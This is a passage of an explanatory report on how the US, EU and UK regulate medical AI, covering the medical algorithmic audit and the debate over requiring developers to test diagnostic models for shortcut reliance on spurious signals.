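The FDA explains how it applies these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which replaced a 2022 version. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency has relaxed its position on software that gives a single recommendation. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the agency will not enforce the device rules against it.

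The exemption assumes that clinicians can catch a bad recommendation if they can review the basis for it. That is reasonable for a published dosing rule but much less so for a deep network, since heat maps gave clinicians little protection in the 2023 vignette study. A developer also has to decide what counts as the "basis" for a network's prediction.

### The European Union

Two EU laws apply to medical AI. One of them, the Medical Device Regulation, requires software to perform reliably for its intended use and developers to verify and validate it according to the state of the art. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually needs an independent body's assessment before sale. The regulation does not require a separate test for spurious signals.

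The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device requires independent assessment. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for "possible biases that are likely to affect the health and safety of persons", and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The data must be relevant and "sufficiently representative", and reflect the setting where the system will be used.

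A link between disease and scanner in the training data could reasonably count as such a bias. But the duty is to examine the data, and a developer can do that carefully, find nothing, and still train a model that relies on a signal too faint for anyone to see.

Article 15 requires the system to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and inconsistencies in its surroundings. A model that fails when a hospital buys a new scanner arguably breaches this article, but it doesn't specify which changes a developer must test for or how much performance may fall.

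The same body checks a product against the Medical Device Regulation and the AI Act in one assessment, and the developer can combine the documents for the two laws.

These AI Act duties do not yet apply to medical devices. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The European Commission's proposal for that law set the later date for products that have their own EU safety rules, so August 2028 is the likely date for medical devices. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a different list in the AI Act, which would stop most high-risk duties from applying to them directly. If legislators adopt that change, Articles 10 and 15 may apply to medical devices only through later rules under the device legislation.

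### The United Kingdom and shared principles

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act and regulates medical AI under its general rules for medical devices. *Translational AI in whole-slide image cancer histopathology* (Matzko, Kucukgoz and colleagues, 2026) compares the routes to market for software that analyses tissue slides. In Britain, such a product needs a UKCA mark or an accepted European CE mark, and the manufacturer registers it with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) where applicable. The MHRA states on its register that an entry does not represent approval or certification, so a hospital cannot take registration as evidence of a safety check.

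The FDA, the MHRA and Health Canada published ten principles of *good machine learning practice* in 2021. The principles call for test data that are independent of the training data, including with respect to patients, equipment and site, and for test plans that consider "potential confounding factors". The International Medical Device Regulators Forum adopted its own version in 2025. The principles are voluntary and do not specify a number of sites, a list of confounders or a passing score.

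All these rules have gaps for models that hospitals build for themselves. Matzko and colleagues note that laboratories in the United States can use their own pathology AI without FDA authorisation, and that the UK has an exemption for health institutions. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has proposed that Congress create a separate framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use. He argues that such models should have some regulation, but not as commercial devices, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*.

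### The medical algorithmic audit

A hospital or developer can do more than the rules require. In *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2022, Xiaoxuan Liu and colleagues proposed the *medical algorithmic audit*, a procedure for finding out how a model fails and what those failures could do to patients. It has six stages:

1. The auditors define what the model is for, who will use it and what effect it should have.
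2. They trace the patient's path through the clinic and list what could go wrong at each step.
3. They collect the model, descriptions of its data and the results of earlier tests.
4. They test the model by looking for patterns in its errors, measuring its performance in subgroups and altering inputs to make it fail.
5. They decide how to reduce the risks they found, for example by retraining the model, restricting its use or not releasing it.
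6. They plan how to monitor the model and when to repeat the audit.

The second stage borrows *failure modes and effects analysis* from engineering. For each possible failure, the auditors can calculate a priority:

priority = severity × likelihood × difficulty of detection.

Here is how this might look for a hip-fracture detector, with invented scores from 1 to 10:

| Possible failure | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Priority |
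|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm on a healthy hip | 2 | 6 | 2 | 24 |
| Missed subtle fracture | 7 | 5 | 6 | 210 |
| Fractures missed on one scanner because of a shortcut | 7 | 4 | 9 | 252 |

The shortcut ranks first because it is the hardest of the three failures to detect, even though it is the least likely. However, the scores are judgements, and they cover only the failures that someone has listed.

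Liu and colleagues illustrated the procedure with a hip-fracture detector from Adelaide. The audit found two obstacles to safe use, even though the detector's AUROC was about 0.99 on Australian patients and 0.98 at an American hospital, which would normally count as a very successful external validation.

One problem was that the alarm threshold chosen in Adelaide gave a different balance between missed fractures and false alarms at the American hospital. The AUROC could not show this difference. A hospital can correct the problem by choosing a new threshold using data from its own patients, if it tests the model before relying on it.

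The detector also made errors more often in patients with abnormal bones, such as those with Paget's disease, which changes the shape and density of bone. Such patients are rare, so the errors barely affected the overall score. A developer could warn doctors not to use the detector on these patients, or collect more examples and retrain it.

Neither fault proves reliance on a spurious signal. The same search through errors could uncover one, as it did for chest drains, but an audit is limited by its methods. Liu and colleagues regard auditing as a joint responsibility of developers and users, which makes sense because developers have the training data and hospitals see the new patients.

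### The dispute over a mandatory check

Liu and colleagues argue that errors from spurious correlations may go unnoticed unless someone looks for them. Patel and colleagues, who reviewed the sepsis model's results, want hospitals to run a silent trial before any clinical use. Both are recommendations for good practice, but the reasoning supports a legal duty to search for shortcuts. A company that searches pays for the work and may have to delay its product, while a competitor that doesn't can sell sooner and report an equally high internal score. Requiring every company to search would remove that advantage.

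In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned that rules for devices that use generative AI could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment if they are too loose or too strict. The comments did not address a check for spurious signals. Covington reports that critics of the FDA's 2022 decision-support guidance, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that the agency had imposed unnecessary conditions that held back innovation.

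Whether a check is worth the delay depends partly on how common serious shortcuts are. If a detector without a shortcut would find 20 extra cases of a disease each month, a check that delays its release by three months results in 60 missed cases. A detector with a shortcut might cause 15 extra missed cases a month for two years before anyone withdraws it, or 360 in total. If the check catches every such detector, it prevents more missed cases than it causes when more than one detector in seven has the fault. If it catches only half of them, more than one in four must have the fault. No study has established the real proportion for products on the market.

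Developers may also lack suitable data. External validation needs enough diseased patients, with reliable labels and records of scanners and treatments. The Indiana collection in the pneumonia study had too few diseased patients. In its draft, the FDA accepts that some patient characteristics may be unavailable and lets developers justify using the data without them. Strictly requiring this information could favour large companies that can afford to collect better records. It would also raise the cost of improving a model. Recertifying software after an update can already be expensive, according to Matzko and colleagues.

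The strongest objection to requiring developers to prove that a model relies on no shortcuts is that no available method reliably reveals every unknown spurious signal. Developers therefore couldn't honestly certify that a model relies on none.

A narrower requirement would avoid this objection. A regulator could require developers to test the model at hospitals with different equipment and routines, report results by scanner and treatment status, run a masking test where the disease has a known location, and publish the findings. Developers can already do all of this. The risk is that they would prepare for the listed tests and that hospitals would treat a pass as proof that the model doesn't rely on spurious signals. The regulator would therefore have to update the list and state what the tests cannot find.

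The United States has recently moved towards lighter review in some areas. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* reports that the FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software on 7 January 2026, the day after it released the revised decision-support guidance. In August, the agency published a discussion paper on generative AI devices. Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) explains that the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the discussion paper drew more than 500 comments with competing views.

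Relying on monitoring after release is easier to defend for generative devices, whose possible inputs and outputs are too varied to test exhaustively. For a detector with a fixed task, monitoring would reveal a shortcut only after it had affected patients.
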